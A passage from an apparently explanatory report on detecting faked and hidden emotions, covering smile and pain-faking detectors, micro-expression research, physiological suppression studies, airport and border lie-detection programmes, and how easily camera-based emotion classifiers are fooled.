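| Cohn and Schmidt, 2004 | Hand-built | 77.3% |
| Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2015 | Hand-built | 89.8% |
| Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2017 | Hand-built | 93.9% |
| RealSmileNet, 2020 | Learned | 82.1% |
| MeshSmileNet, 2022 | Learned | 85.0% |
| DeepMarkerNet, 2024 | Learned, with hand-built features as a training aid | 87.9% |
| HadaSmileNet, 2025 | Both | 88.7% |

The 2017 system still scores highest, but it needs a person to mark the facial points at the start, whereas HadaSmileNet does not. HadaSmileNet classifies only about ten more of the 1,240 clips correctly than DeepMarkerNet, a difference smaller than the uncertainty about some of the older scores. For example, *Detection of Genuine and Posed Facial Expressions of Emotion* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of nearly 30 detection methods, lists the 2015 system at 92.1 per cent instead of 89.8.

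To find out what HadaSmileNet relies on, its developers removed some of the hand-built features and trained it again. Accuracy fell from 88.7 per cent to 83.2 without the duration features, to 81.9 without the cheek features, and only to 87.6 without the lip features.

The detector's success may come partly from the task each person was given, because duration was important in telling the smiles apart. The film-induced smiles in this collection lasted about two seconds longer than the posed ones, perhaps only because the films stayed funny. A shop assistant who holds a polite smile for as long as a customer keeps talking would also match the duration of a "felt" smile.

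Researchers also disagree about which part of the face is most informative. According to the 2021 survey, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues got the best results from the eyelids, while Mandal and Ouarti did slightly better with the lips (73.4 per cent) than with the eyes (71.1 per cent). HadaSmileNet depends most on the cheeks. The eyelids and cheeks were more useful for adults, and the lip corners were more useful for people under 18.

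### Near-perfect scores on small collections

HadaSmileNet scored 98.5 per cent or more on three smaller collections of smiles, but those scores are less impressive than they look.

The SPOS corpus contains expressions from only seven people, filmed with an ordinary camera and an infrared one. Its makers used the participants' own reports of their emotions when labelling the spontaneous clips, which is a strength. In the original research, Pfister and colleagues detected posed expressions with 72 per cent accuracy from the ordinary pictures and 80 per cent when they added the infrared ones, according to Jia and colleagues' survey.

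SPOS has 66 clips of felt smiles and 14 of posed ones. A program that labelled every smile as felt would score 82.5 per cent, more than any of the six hand-built systems that Hasan and colleagues list for this test. That program would never detect a posed smile, so the six systems may still have been more useful, but their accuracy figures don't show it. HadaSmileNet's 98.5 per cent is clearly better, though it is based on very few posed smiles.

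The BBC collection has 20 clips, so HadaSmileNet's improvement on the previous best, from 95 to 100 per cent, is a difference of one clip.

In the MMI collection, the felt and posed smiles come from separate recordings with different resolutions and frame rates, so a program could score well by recognising the recording. However, HadaSmileNet also scored 99.6 per cent on MMI, and 95.2 per cent on SPOS, after training only on UvA-NEMO, so it can't have learned MMI's formats beforehand. The frame rate may still have helped, because posed smiles start faster than felt ones and MMI's frame rates exaggerate the difference. Hasan and colleagues report 25 frames a second for the posed clips and 29 for the felt ones, so the same movement looks about 16 per cent faster from frame to frame in the posed clips.

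Software trained to tell posed smiles from induced ones in one collection can also do so in another, which is the best evidence that the two kinds of smile differ in similar ways in different laboratories. Tests across collections are rare, according to the 2021 survey, and researchers have no common procedure for recording or testing, so most published scores are hard to compare.

### Faked and real pain

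Pain isn't one of the six traditional emotions, but people sometimes have good reasons to fake it, such as a claim for compensation. Littlewort, Bartlett and Lee (2009), in *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions Displayed During Posed and Genuine Pain*, filmed 26 students who held a forearm in water three times, for a minute each. The first time, the water was at 20°C and they just sat there. The second time, it was again at 20°C, but they had to fake pain well enough to convince an expert. The third time, it was at 3°C, and the pain was real.

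The researchers showed the videos to 170 other students, who judged 49 per cent of them correctly, no better than chance. They then built a two-stage detector, whose first stage measured 20 facial actions in every frame. Fakers generally moved their faces more, and the clearest difference was in the brow lowerer, AU4. Nine of the 26 students lowered their brows markedly more when faking than when in real pain, and none lowered them markedly more when the pain was real. A human coder confirmed the difference in AU4, but needed 60 hours to code about 13 minutes of video.

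The researchers trained the second stage on 25 of the students and tested it on the 26th, repeating this until every student had been the test case. A first version used simple statistics, such as the maximum and median of each action. Given one faked and one real recording chosen at random, it would rank them correctly 72 per cent of the time. A later version measured the strength and length of each burst of movement, and it picked out the faked recording in 88 per cent of pairs.

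Telling which of two recordings is faked is easier than judging one recording alone. A doctor has to judge whether a single patient is faking, with no second video for comparison. If the detector's scores for real and faked pain follow two bell curves of equal width, 88 per cent accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 80 per cent on single recordings.

The order of the recordings also matters. These students faked the pain of ice water before they had felt it. Littlewort and colleagues also filmed a second group that felt the pain first, but left it out of the analysis because copying a pain one has just felt is a different task from imagining it. That was reasonable for a first experiment, but most people who fake pain in a clinic have felt something like it before.

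Bartlett, Littlewort and colleagues published a larger comparison of software with human observers in 2014. According to University at Buffalo's *OUCH! Computer system spots fake expressions of pain better than people* (2014), 205 observers took part in two experiments. Untrained observers did no better than chance at telling real pain from faked, trained observers were right 55 per cent of the time, and the software was right 85 per cent of the time. IASP's *Decoding Fake Pain* explains that the researchers trained people by showing them pairs of videos of the same person and telling them which was fake.

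The most useful clue this time was the mouth, which fakers opened and closed too regularly and with too little variation. UC San Diego's *Computers spot false faces better than people* adds that whether any single muscle moved did not reveal the fakers, so someone who looked only for a lowered brow or a raised cheek would miss what the software used.

The large gap between 85 and 55 per cent doesn't mean that software understands pain better than people do. The software was trained on the same kind of recording that it judged, down to the ice water and the camera. The observers saw only silent faces, while a doctor can also ask questions and examine the patient. According to IASP's article, a detector may misclassify people who express real pain in an unusual way.

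Discussions of faked pain still rely heavily on these two experiments. *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment*, a 2026 review, bases its faked-pain section on two cold-water experiments with the same scores of 85 and 88 per cent.

### The 2017 contest on true and fake emotions

In 2017 ChaLearn, which organises machine learning contests, held its first contest on telling real emotions from fake ones. The videos came from a collection called SASE-FE, which *Automatic Recognition of Facial Displays of Unfelt Emotions* (Kulkarni, Corneanu and colleagues, 2017) describes in detail. The people filmed watched film scenes meant to evoke anger, contempt, disgust, happiness, sadness or surprise, and showed the matching expression. The researchers then unexpectedly asked them for a contrasting expression, such as happiness after a sad scene, so the fake clips show attempts at masking.

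The contest used 12 clips of each of 50 people. Teams trained their programs on the clips of 40 people, tuned them on those of another five and took the final test on those of the last five. Two teams tied for first place, with 40 of the 60 test clips correct (66.7 per cent). Other entries in Kulkarni and colleagues' list scored between 51.7 and 65 per cent. *Results and Analysis of ChaLearn LAP Multi-Modal Isolated and Continuous Gesture Recognition* (Wan, Escalera and colleagues, 2017) gives the winning score as 67.7 per cent, but no whole number of clips out of 60 produces that figure.

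One of the winning teams, Saxen, Werner and Al-Hamadi, admitted to having "changed the rules". Their paper, *Learning to Rank Authenticity from Facial Activity Descriptors*, explains that every test person had one real and one fake clip of each emotion. Their program compared the two and chose the one that looked more authentic, using the strength of seven action units over time. Because it judged clips in pairs, the team's 40 correct clips amount to 20 correct pairs out of 30. Tossing a coin for each pair would do at least that well about one time in 20, so the result is weak evidence that the method works on new people.

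*Real vs. Fake Emotion Challenge* (Saxen, Werner and Al-Hamadi, 2017) also reports a test of 22 human observers, whom the program beat by a large margin. The program did better when it compared pairs of clips than when it judged each clip separately, but people gained no significant advantage from seeing both clips.

The labels are the weakest part of the contest. Participants had to show an expression in the "true" clips as well, so those may be partly posed. Some observers told the winning team that all the videos looked fake, and the team asked in its slides whether the real contrast was "Fake vs. Fake?" Kulkarni and colleagues asked participants whether they had felt the intended emotion. Most said yes, but the researchers didn't record the answers, so nobody can remove the clips of those who said no.

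The clips may also have contained an unintended clue. ChaLearn's *2017 Looking at People ICCV Challenge* (2017) describes the true clips as starting from a neutral face and the fake ones as starting from another emotion. A program could then tell them apart by checking the first frames for traces of another expression. But Kulkarni and colleagues write that participants returned to a neutral face in between. If the clue was there, the low scores suggest the teams made little use of it.

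### Anger, fear and other emotions

Kulkarni and colleagues later tested their own detector on each emotion in SASE-FE separately. Guessing would be right half the time in both columns.

| Emotion | Felt clips it recognised as felt | Faked clips it recognised as faked |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 76.7% | 65.4% |
| Anger | 72.5% | 66.3% |
| Sadness | 71.5% | 61.3% |
| Surprise | 71.3% | 63.4% |
| Disgust | 66.4% | 59.7% |
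| Contempt | 63.4% | 58.3% |

The detector was wrong about more than a third of faked happy faces and more than two-fifths of faked contemptuous ones. The researchers suggest that contempt is easy to fake because it shows mainly around the mouth, which people can move quickly at will.

The paper also gives a score of 70.2 per cent for choosing among all 12 combinations of emotion and authenticity. That is higher than the table's average of about 66 per cent for the simpler choice, which suggests that the researchers calculated the two results differently. They compare the 70.2 per cent with the contest winners' 66.7 per cent, but the ChaLearn contest scored only "true" or "fake", so the comparison doesn't show that the researchers' system was better.

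Even the ranking of emotions by score is unstable. Jia and colleagues' survey describes another system that scored 80 per cent on both disgust and happiness in SASE-FE, and 50 per cent on contempt. With five test people, there would be only ten clips per emotion, so one clip would change a score by ten points.

SASE-FE doesn't include fear, but a collection called USTC-NVIE does. One method scored 98.7 per cent on USTC-NVIE and 76.1 per cent on SPOS. The survey attributes gaps like this to the small size of SPOS, but the format of the recordings may also contribute. In its description, USTC-NVIE's spontaneous expressions are sequences of pictures from onset to apex, while the posed ones are single pictures at the apex, so a program might again learn to recognise the format instead of the expression.

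There is also little reason to expect a detector of faked smiles to work on other emotions. In research summarised by the survey, the mouth was the most useful region for detecting posed sadness and the nose for surprise, while the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth were all important for anger. Better data would help, and *Padova Emotional Dataset of Facial Expressions (PEDFE)* (Miolla, Cardaioli and Scarpazza, 2022) provides 707 genuine and 751 posed clips of the six traditional emotions, from 56 people.

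### Fakers with nothing to gain

A student who fakes pain for a psychologist usually loses nothing if the attempt fails. Someone claiming compensation may have had months to prepare, and may be exaggerating the pain of a real injury, so that the expression is neither entirely real nor entirely fake. Having something to lose could make people fake more carefully or make them visibly nervous, and experiments with volunteers can't show which effect is stronger.

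Researchers have also studied other kinds of fakers, but most were still told to fake. In *Analyzing facial action units in children to differentiate genuine and fake pain*, Alkhouli, Al-Nerabieah and Dashash (2023) studied 300 Syrian children aged six to nine who had just had a dental injection. They asked the children to mimic the pain they had felt, then compared the action units in the real and mimicked expressions. The children knew the pain they were imitating, but they had no reason to fool anyone.

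### When few expressions are faked

Most tests contain roughly equal numbers of felt and faked expressions, which is rare in real life. Suppose a detector is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds, and a clinic uses it on 1,000 patients who show pain, 5 per cent of whom are faking.

| | Detector answers "faked" | Detector answers "felt" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faking | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| In real pain | 95 | 855 | 950 |
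| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 patients the detector accuses are faking:

45 ÷ 140 = 0.32

So about two in three accusations are false, even though the detector is right 90 per cent of the time. A clinic that believed everyone would be right 95 per cent of the time, although it would catch no fakers. The answer "felt" is much more dependable, since 855 of the 860 patients who get it are in real pain, but that only raises the proportion from 95 per cent before the test to about 99 per cent.

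The next table shows how often different detectors would be right when they label an expression "faked". The second row uses the estimate of 80 per cent for single recordings of pain. The third uses the averages from Kulkarni and colleagues' results, in which the detector found 62 per cent of faked expressions and wrongly labelled 30 per cent of felt ones as faked.

| Detector | 5% of expressions faked | 50% faked | 80% faked |
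|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time on both kinds | 32% | 90% | 97% |
| Right 80% of the time on both kinds | 17% | 80% | 94% |
| Averages on SASE-FE | 10% | 68% | 89% |

The last column might describe smiles at a shop counter, where most are polite rather than felt. The detector would usually be right to call one faked, but a manager who requires staff to smile already knows that most of the smiles are faked. Detection would be most useful where faking is rare and serious, but in those settings most of the expressions the detector calls faked are genuine.

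A detector that still caught 90 per cent of the fakers could wrongly accuse at most 4.7 per cent of honest patients before more than half of the clinic's accusations were wrong. None of the experiments on pain came near an error rate that low.

### Practice and feedback

Practice would probably help a person fool a detector, but the experiments above can't show how much. The researchers trained their detectors on expressions they had already recorded, so none of the fakers could have rehearsed using the detector's answers as feedback.

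The researchers expected practice to matter. Kulkarni and colleagues decided against repeated sessions partly because participants might learn to simulate the expressions better. Littlewort and colleagues treated faking by people who had just felt the pain as a separate problem.

Some of these clues look easy to fake. Anyone can hold a smile for two seconds longer, and most people can raise their cheeks on request. HadaSmileNet still scored 83.2 per cent when trained without smile durations, but that doesn't measure how well it would detect a fake smile that someone deliberately holds for longer. If a detector uses long duration as evidence that a smile is felt, such a smile would make it less accurate than if it had no duration data. The irregular way the mouth opens in real pain may be harder to fake, because people don't know how their own mouths move.

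Feedback would help even someone who learned nothing from it. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of faked expressions, and each new attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing. The chance that at least one of n attempts passes is:

1 − 0.9^n

After 22 attempts, the chance that at least one faked expression has passed is 90 per cent. A person who can submit a recording could keep trying at home and send only the one that passed, but in front of a live camera they would have to repeat that expression on demand. One person's attempts also resemble each other, so the number needed might range from one for a

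talented faker to many more than 22 for an obvious one.

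## Can people hide what they feel?

People can usually hide an emotion well enough to fool an onlooker, but few keep every trace of it off their faces. These traces tend to last longer than a "micro-expression", and similar ones appear on people who are hiding nothing. Someone who keeps a straight face may feel the emotion just as strongly, and skin sensors can detect the body's arousal. Neither the facial traces nor the arousal has proved to be a reliable sign of lying.

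### The leakage hypothesis

Charles Darwin suggested in 1872 that people can't fully hold back some of the facial movements that go with strong emotion, and can't make those movements at will when they don't feel the emotion. Ten Brinke, Porter and Baker (2011) call these two claims the inhibition hypothesis. In *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception*, Ekman and Friesen (1969) built on Darwin's idea to explain how people give themselves away while deceiving someone.

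They distinguished leakage, which reveals the hidden information, from deception clues, which reveal only that the person is hiding something. If a shop assistant smiles at a rude customer and a snarl briefly crosses her face, her anger has leaked. If her smile merely lasts too long, the customer may suspect that it is fake but not know what she feels.

Ekman and Friesen wrote that the face is "equipped to lie the most and leak the most". Other people watch the face closely and comment on it, so we learn to control it, but we pay less attention to our hands and least of all to our feet. Ekman and Friesen therefore expected people to deceive best with their faces, and the feet to be a good place to look for signs of hidden feelings. But the face also leaks, because its muscles are so fast that an expression can begin before the person notices and stops it.

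In 1969, Ekman and Friesen called very brief facial expressions micro displays. Some are fragments of an expression that the person cut short, while others are complete expressions that pass much faster than usual. Haggard and Isaacs had described them in 1966, after watching films of psychotherapy in slow motion. A patient's face could go from a smile to a grimace and back within three to five frames, or about an eighth to a fifth of a second.

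In later books, Ekman usually wrote that a micro-expression lasts between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second. Matsumoto and Hwang (2018), in *Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent*, found no published measurements to support those limits. They also point out that Ekman and Friesen's early films ran at 24 frames a second, so an expression lasting 1/25 of a second could have fallen between two frames. Many researchers now use half a second as the upper limit.

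### How often faces leak

By 2006, police and airport security staff had taken up the idea of micro-expressions, but Porter and ten Brinke (2010) recall in *The truth about lies* that they could find no published experiments on them. They ran one themselves and published it as *Reading Between the Lies* (2008). Participants looked at disgusting, sad, frightening, happy and neutral pictures. For each picture, they had to show what they felt, fake an emotion, mask their feeling or keep a blank face. Coders who didn't know which expressions were sincere then examined 697 expressions frame by frame.

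Every participant showed an unintended emotion at least once, and masked expressions contained more unintended emotion than sincere ones. It usually appeared in only the upper or lower half of the face, such as a smirk during an attempt to look sad, and often lasted up to a second. Micro-expressions, which last 1/25 to 1/5 of a second, occurred in only 2 per cent of the expressions, and 22 per cent of participants showed one. Some occurred in sincere expressions.

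The finding that everyone leaked sounds stronger than it is. The reported figures fit 41 people who made 17 expressions each. If every expression had just a one-in-four chance of containing a leak, the chance that a given person leaked at least once would be:

1 − 0.75^17 = 0.99

Porter, ten Brinke and Wallace coded another 1,711 expressions for an experiment published in 2012, and compared people's reactions to strongly and mildly emotional pictures. Leaks lasted longer when people masked a strong emotion than a mild one. When people tried to look blank, a strong emotion made a leak in the upper face more likely. Fearful expressions leaked the most and happy ones the least. Burgoon (2018), in *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar*, notes that no micro-expression involved both the upper and lower face, and only a quarter of the participants showed a partial one.

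These results support Darwin's idea that strong emotions are hard to hold back completely. They give much less support to the popular account of micro-expressions, because most leaks lasted longer and covered less of the face than that account suggests.

The definition of a leak also matters. In *Would I lie to you?*, Porter, ten Brinke and colleagues (2011) used the same method on 2,437 expressions by 100 students, and counted every frame that showed an emotion other than the intended one, whether or not it was the emotion the student was hiding. The coders found such frames in sincere expressions too. Students who described themselves as manipulative had shorter leaks both when they were deceiving and when they were sincere, so they may have steadier faces rather than a special skill at hiding emotion.

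Untrained observers did slightly better than chance at telling sincere expressions from deceptive ones in the 2008 experiment, and no better than chance in the 2012 one. A leak that a coder finds by going through a video frame by frame may not help someone watching in person.

### Collecting micro-expressions

Engineers mostly study micro-expressions with two video collections, CASME II from China and SAMM from Britain. To get people to hide real feelings, CASME II showed them emotional films and told them to keep a neutral face or suppress any expression they noticed. SAMM chose material to suit each participant and offered a £50 prize to whoever hid their emotions best.

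According to *MEDN* (2026), CASME II's makers selected 255 usable clips of 26 people from nearly 3,000 facial movements, and SAMM has 159 clips. CASME II's makers based their emotion labels on the action units, the content of the film and the participant's own report. *EPIR* (2026) lists the categories as happiness, disgust, surprise, "repression" and "others". The last two don't name an emotion, so a program can label a clip correctly without identifying what the person felt. For some tests, researchers merge the categories into positive, negative and surprise.

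Everyone in these collections was trying to hide their feelings. The clips therefore can't show how often people who aren't hiding anything make the same quick movements, which a security officer would need to know.

### Finding micro-expressions in long videos

Software has to find a micro-expression before it can classify it. *Boosting Micro-Expression Analysis via Prior-Guided Video-Level Regression* (Guo, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that does both. It first measures movement in key regions of the face using optical flow, which estimates how far each part of the picture has moved. A neural network then uses these measurements to estimate the probability that each frame belongs to a micro-expression.

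The program then finds peaks in that probability and extends each one forwards and backwards in time until the probability has been below a threshold for two frames in a row. The threshold is low up to the typical length of a micro-expression and higher beyond it, so the program includes unusually long expressions only if the evidence is strong. It then assigns an emotion to each stretch it has found.

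The table compares this program with *STAG* (2026), a system that classifies clips someone has already cut out. SAMM-LV contains the long videos that SAMM's clips come from, and CAS(ME)³ is a newer Chinese collection with 860 micro-expressions.

| Task | Collection | F1, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a clip already cut out, three categories | CASME II | 87 |
| Classify a clip already cut out, five categories | CASME II | 78 |
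| Classify the expressions the program found | SAMM-LV | 69 |
| Classify the expressions the program found | CAS(ME)³ | 56 |
| Find micro-expressions in long videos | SAMM-LV | 29 |
| Find micro-expressions in long videos | CAS(ME)³ | 10 |
| Find them in unseen contest videos | SAMM | 9 |
| Find them in unseen contest videos | CAS(ME)³ | 10 |

*Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026) warns against comparing scores that come from different categories, data splits or measures, so small differences in the table mean little. The gap between the scores for classifying micro-expressions and for finding them is too large to dismiss for that reason. If a program with an F1 of 10 reported as many micro-expressions as there really were, nine in ten of its reports would be wrong, and it would miss nine in ten of the real ones.

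Guo, Zou and colleagues' program led the 2025 contest that supplied the unseen videos. The organisers' baseline system did far worse. Fan, Yap and colleagues (2025) report in *MEGC2025* that this baseline found six micro-expressions in the SAMM videos, missed 202 and raised 217 false alarms. They say the main obstacle is finding the expressions.

General AI models have not solved the problem either, although researchers have mainly tested small ones. For the 2026 contest, *MEGC2026* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two versions of Alibaba's Qwen could classify 24 short clips as positive, negative or surprise. In three of the four tests, the scores match those of a program that gives every clip the same answer. On long videos, the models miscounted the micro-expressions by an average of seven to eight per video. Extra training barely changed this error, but it used recordings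 of only ten people.

### What happens when people suppress an expression

The psychologists James Gross and Robert Levenson tested how suppressing an emotion affects a person's face, feelings and body. For *Emotional Suppression* (1993), they showed 85 people a short film meant to disgust them. Some simply watched it, while others had to behave so that an onlooker would not know they were feeling anything.

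The people who suppressed their expressions moved their faces less and blinked more, but they reported just as much disgust as the others. Their heart rates fell, probably because they also moved their bodies less. However, their skin conductance and some measures of circulation suggested more activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action.

In *Hiding Feelings* (1997), Gross and Levenson showed 180 women a sad film, a neutral one and an amusing one. Suppression again reduced facial expression. It also reduced the amusement the women reported, but not the sadness. Sympathetic activity increased with suppression during the sad and amusing films, but not during the neutral one. Keeping still therefore can't explain all of this increase, which seems to depend on having an emotion to hold back.

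A shop assistant who looks blank while a customer insults her may be as angry as one who scowls. Someone who measured only her heart rate might conclude that she was calm.

### Heart rate, sweat and the Penn State sensor

Skin conductance is harder to control than a facial expression, because people can't stop sweating at will the way they can relax a frown. Heart rate is somewhat easier to influence, for instance by breathing slowly. People can also raise both on purpose, by doing difficult sums in their heads or biting their tongues.

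Barrett and colleagues' review showed that neither signal identifies an emotion by itself. Both can rise when someone is afraid, angry, excited or climbing stairs.

The polygraph, or lie detector, records signals such as breathing, pulse and sweating. Porter and ten Brinke conclude that the most common method, which compares reactions to accusing questions with reactions to other uncomfortable ones, often classifies honest suspects as liars. Another method, which tests for knowledge that only the culprit should have, leads to fewer false accusations but misses more liars. People have also learned to defeat the polygraph with countermeasures.

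In 2025 engineers at Penn State University presented a sensor that combines several signals, which they hoped would make it better at recognising emotions. *This sticker reads emotions (even the ones you try to hide)* (DeGeurin, 2025) describes a stretchy patch, about the size of a plaster, that measures skin temperature, sweat, heart rate and blood oxygen. An AI model used these readings to identify the wearer's emotion and was right 89 per cent of the time.

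Volunteers first acted out facial expressions, which the system classified with about 96 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was 89 per cent when volunteers watched film clips chosen to evoke emotions, and so probably did feel something. But the system's answer counted as correct if it matched the emotion the clip was meant to evoke, whatever the volunteer really felt.

Testing the headline's claim about emotions "you try to hide" would require a different experiment, in which people watch the same clips while trying to suppress or mask their reactions. Gross and Levenson found that suppression itself changes heart rate and sweating, so a model trained on people who were reacting freely might misclassify those changes as a different emotion. The patch could still be useful to a doctor whose patient agrees to wear it.

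### Hidden emotions and lies

Hiding an emotion differs from lying, because a liar may have no emotion to hide. A practised smuggler may feel calm as he tells a customs officer that his bag contains only clothes.

Even when a hidden emotion clearly shows on someone's face, the expression doesn't reveal what caused it. Porter and ten Brinke give the example of a suspect who briefly looks afraid. He may fear that the police will find him out, or that they will accuse him of something he didn't do. Burgoon adds that liars may feel guilt or fear, but also relief, or pleasure at getting away with the lie. When little is at stake, they may feel nothing in particular.

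People might leak more emotion when a lie has serious consequences. In *Cry Me a River*, ten Brinke and Porter (2012) studied 78 people who had appeared on television to plead for the return of a missing relative. Courts later convicted about half of them of killing that relative. The killers showed less convincing grief and more signs of happiness than the honest relatives. However, Burgoon reports that these expressions lasted about a second or longer. The researchers found only six micro-expressions among the killers and eight among the honest relatives.

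Ten Brinke's thesis, *Darwin the detective* (2012), reports that a combination of facial cues and word choice correctly classified 90 per cent of the pleaders as honest or lying. Because the cues included words, the score doesn't show that lies can be detected from the face alone. It also may not apply to other lies, since few resemble a killer's televised plea. In another experiment, police officers who watched pleas of this kind did no better than chance at identifying the liars.

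The best evidence that micro-expressions are a sign of lying comes from Matsumoto and Hwang, who work for Humintell, a company that teaches people to read expressions. They told 77 participants either to steal a $100 cheque or just to look at it. Each participant first had to pass a checkpoint, where an actor in a security uniform asked what they intended to do. Participants earned more money if the actor and later interviewers believed them.

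The researchers counted expressions of negative emotions during the three questions on which the would-be thieves had to lie. When they used the traditional maximum duration of a fifth of a second, they found just one micro-expression, too few to be useful. When they raised the maximum to half a second, 19 of the 40 liars showed at least one, compared with three of the 36 truth-tellers in the analysis. Classifying everyone with such an expression as a liar and everyone else as truthful would have been correct for 68 per cent of the participants.

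That is a real difference, but the rule would have missed more than half the liars. Matsumoto and Hwang tried several time limits on the same small group. They call the study exploratory and recommend repeating it with more people and with predictions registered in advance. Their results also don't show that quickness itself matters, because a limit of one second worked better, at 78 per cent.

Burgoon proposes looking for stillness as a sign of lying. In several experiments, liars moved their heads and faces less than truth-tellers, perhaps because they were concentrating on controlling themselves. Hurley and Frank found that people who tried to suppress one facial movement also tended to suppress others. But honest people may also stiffen under questioning, so stillness, like a frightened look, can be ambiguous.

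### Lie detection at airports and borders

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) applied these ideas in 2007 with a programme called SPOT, in which officers watched airport passengers for suspicious behaviour, including micro-expressions. According to The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work*, the programme used 94 criteria and had cost $900 million by 2013. Porter and ten Brinke thought the TSA had adopted micro-expressions too early, given how little research existed.

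The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reached a similar conclusion in 2013. It recommended that the TSA limit funding for the programme until it had scientific evidence that the behaviours could identify dangerous passengers. Burgoon cites GAO figures for 2011 and 2012, when about 370 of 61,000 passenger referrals (0.6 per cent) led to an arrest. Even those arrests may not show that the programme identified dangerous passengers, because police can arrest someone over an old warrant or for carrying drugs.

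The TSA later shortened its list to 36 behaviours. In 2017 the GAO examined the agency's supporting sources and found no valid evidence for 28 of them. The audits show that the TSA ran the programme for a decade without establishing that most of its signs worked. Because they cover many kinds of behaviour, they can't show how well micro-expressions would have worked on their own.

The European Union funded a trial of an automated version, the iBorderCtrl project, from 2016 to 2019. The project developed an online interview in which a computer-generated border guard questioned travellers through a webcam, while software scored their small facial movements for signs of deceit. In 2018 its developers reported an accuracy of about 75 per cent, based on some 30 volunteers who played honest or deceptive travellers. The volunteers who pretended to smuggle something in a suitcase faced none of the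 risks of really doing it.

If one traveller in 1,000 were lying, a system with that accuracy would flag about 333 honest people for every liar it caught. A reporter for *The Intercept* tried the system at the Hungarian border in 2019. She said she had answered honestly, but it flagged four of her 16 answers as false. One person's test can't establish an error rate, but it illustrates this kind of mistake.

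General AI models have not been reliable lie detectors so far. In *The (In)efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) had AI models judge recordings of people who were lying or telling the truth. In interrogations, the models recognised about 86 per cent of the lies, largely because they judged most people to be lying, but only 20 per cent of the truths. With equal numbers of lies and truths, that is 53 per cent accuracy overall, barely better than guessing.

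The Skeptic's article, published in December 2026, also concludes that AI is no better than people at spotting liars. Newer models may well improve on the 2025 scores, since they are better at interpreting video and speech. To show that these models can detect lies, researchers would have to test them on people who weren't in their training data and have independent proof of who lied. The test would also have to include many honest people who were nervous.

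## How easily can a camera-based system be fooled?

Anyone who can smile on request can usually get a camera-based system to report happiness. Other emotions are harder to fake, at least for people who can't act, but keeping a blank face often hides an emotion because the system then returns "neutral". Systems also make mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. A face mask can halve a network's accuracy, an illness can stiffen a face, and software can alter a picture before it reaches the classifier.

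### Why a smile is enough

In the EMFACS list of prototypical expressions, AU12, the pull at the lip corners, appears only under happiness. Happiness is also the only clearly pleasant emotion among the usual six. Happiness is therefore the obvious label for a program to give a smile, whether the person is delighted, embarrassed or being polite. In *Human Observers and Automated Assessment of Dynamic Emotional Facial Expressions*, software classified happiness better than sadness, anger or fear, and AU12 was the movement that marked happiness. Affdex also bases most of its happiness score on AU12.

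*Discrimination between smiling faces* (Del Líbano, Calvo and colleagues, 2018) tested how much the rest of the face matters. The researchers took photographs of 24 people posing a full smile and replaced the upper half of each face with the same person's eyes and brows from another expression, varying its strength in ten steps. One hundred students judged whether the faces looked happy, and the commercial program Facet analyzed the same pictures. The table shows how strong the expression in the eyes had to be before each change became statistically reliable.

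| Eyes above the smile | Fewer students answered "happy" | Most students answered "not happy" | Facet's happiness score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Fearful | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Disgusted | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| Sad | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| Surprised | 40% | 100% | 60% |
| Neutral | 50% | 100% | Never |

Of these, a smile below neutral eyes is probably the closest to a smile put on for a camera, and Facet's score never distinguished it from a full happy face. The last column also favors the software, since a lower score can still be high enough for the label "happy".

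Facet reports its scores as logarithms of the odds:

score = log₁₀(p ÷ (1 − p))

For full happy faces, the average score for AU12 was 4.29, or odds of about 20,000 to 1 that the lip corners had risen. When the same mouth was paired with angry eyes, the score was 3.62, or about 4,000 to 1. The eyes affected the program's score for the mouth, but far too little to put the smile in doubt. The students' answers depended mostly on how pleasant they found the whole face.

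The composite pictures may make Facet look slightly worse than it is. The researchers joined the two halves at the bridge of the nose, so the cheeks still came from the full smile. Someone who smiled with only their mouth would give the program less evidence of happiness.

Vision-language models may rely on an even simpler cue, whether a person's teeth are visible. In *Reading Smiles*, Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested ten such models on 3,500 AffectNet pictures, 500 for each of six emotions and neutral. An annotator had marked whether teeth were visible in each picture. Averaged over the seven categories, the best model (GPT-4o in the paper's text, but GPT-4o-mini in its list of models) recognised 56 per cent of the faces with visible teeth and 45 per cent of the others. For a specialised emotion network, the figures were 46 and 39 per cent.

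The model also listed the features of each face, sometimes including teeth that weren't visible. It labelled most of those faces happy, including every surprised one. Tsangko and colleagues conclude that it treats teeth as a sign of a smile, and a smile as a sign of happiness.

A system that took visible teeth as a sign of happiness would often be wrong. Only 378 of the 1,744 pictures with visible teeth, or 22 per cent, were in the happy category, because frightened and disgusted people bared their teeth nearly as often (329 and 309 pictures).

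The evidence suggests that the model uses this shortcut, but there are other explanations. People who show their teeth may be making stronger expressions, which are easier to recognise. The model also named the emotion before it listed the features, so it may have reported teeth because it had already answered "happiness". The researchers' instructions also included a sample answer that paired happiness with visible teeth and raised eyebrows. That could explain why raised eyebrows, a standard feature of surprise and fear, predicted the model's pleasantness ratings much more strongly than teeth did. Editing the teeth in or out of the same photographs would be a better test.

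### Posing for a classifier

Emojify, an online project led by the Cambridge researcher Alexa Hagerty, let visitors try to fool emotion recognition software. Engadget's *This browser game shows the limits of AI emotion recognition software* describes a game in which players produce six emotions for their webcam, and says the software is easy to trick with a fake smile. Goethe-Institut's *Emotion Recognition Technologies*, an interview with Hagerty, describes another game about winks and blinks, which a model can't tell apart without knowing the context. Hagerty told Tech Monitor that people smile for reasons other than happiness, such as embarrassment. The games were meant to start a public discussion, so they don't show how often a fake expression fools the software.

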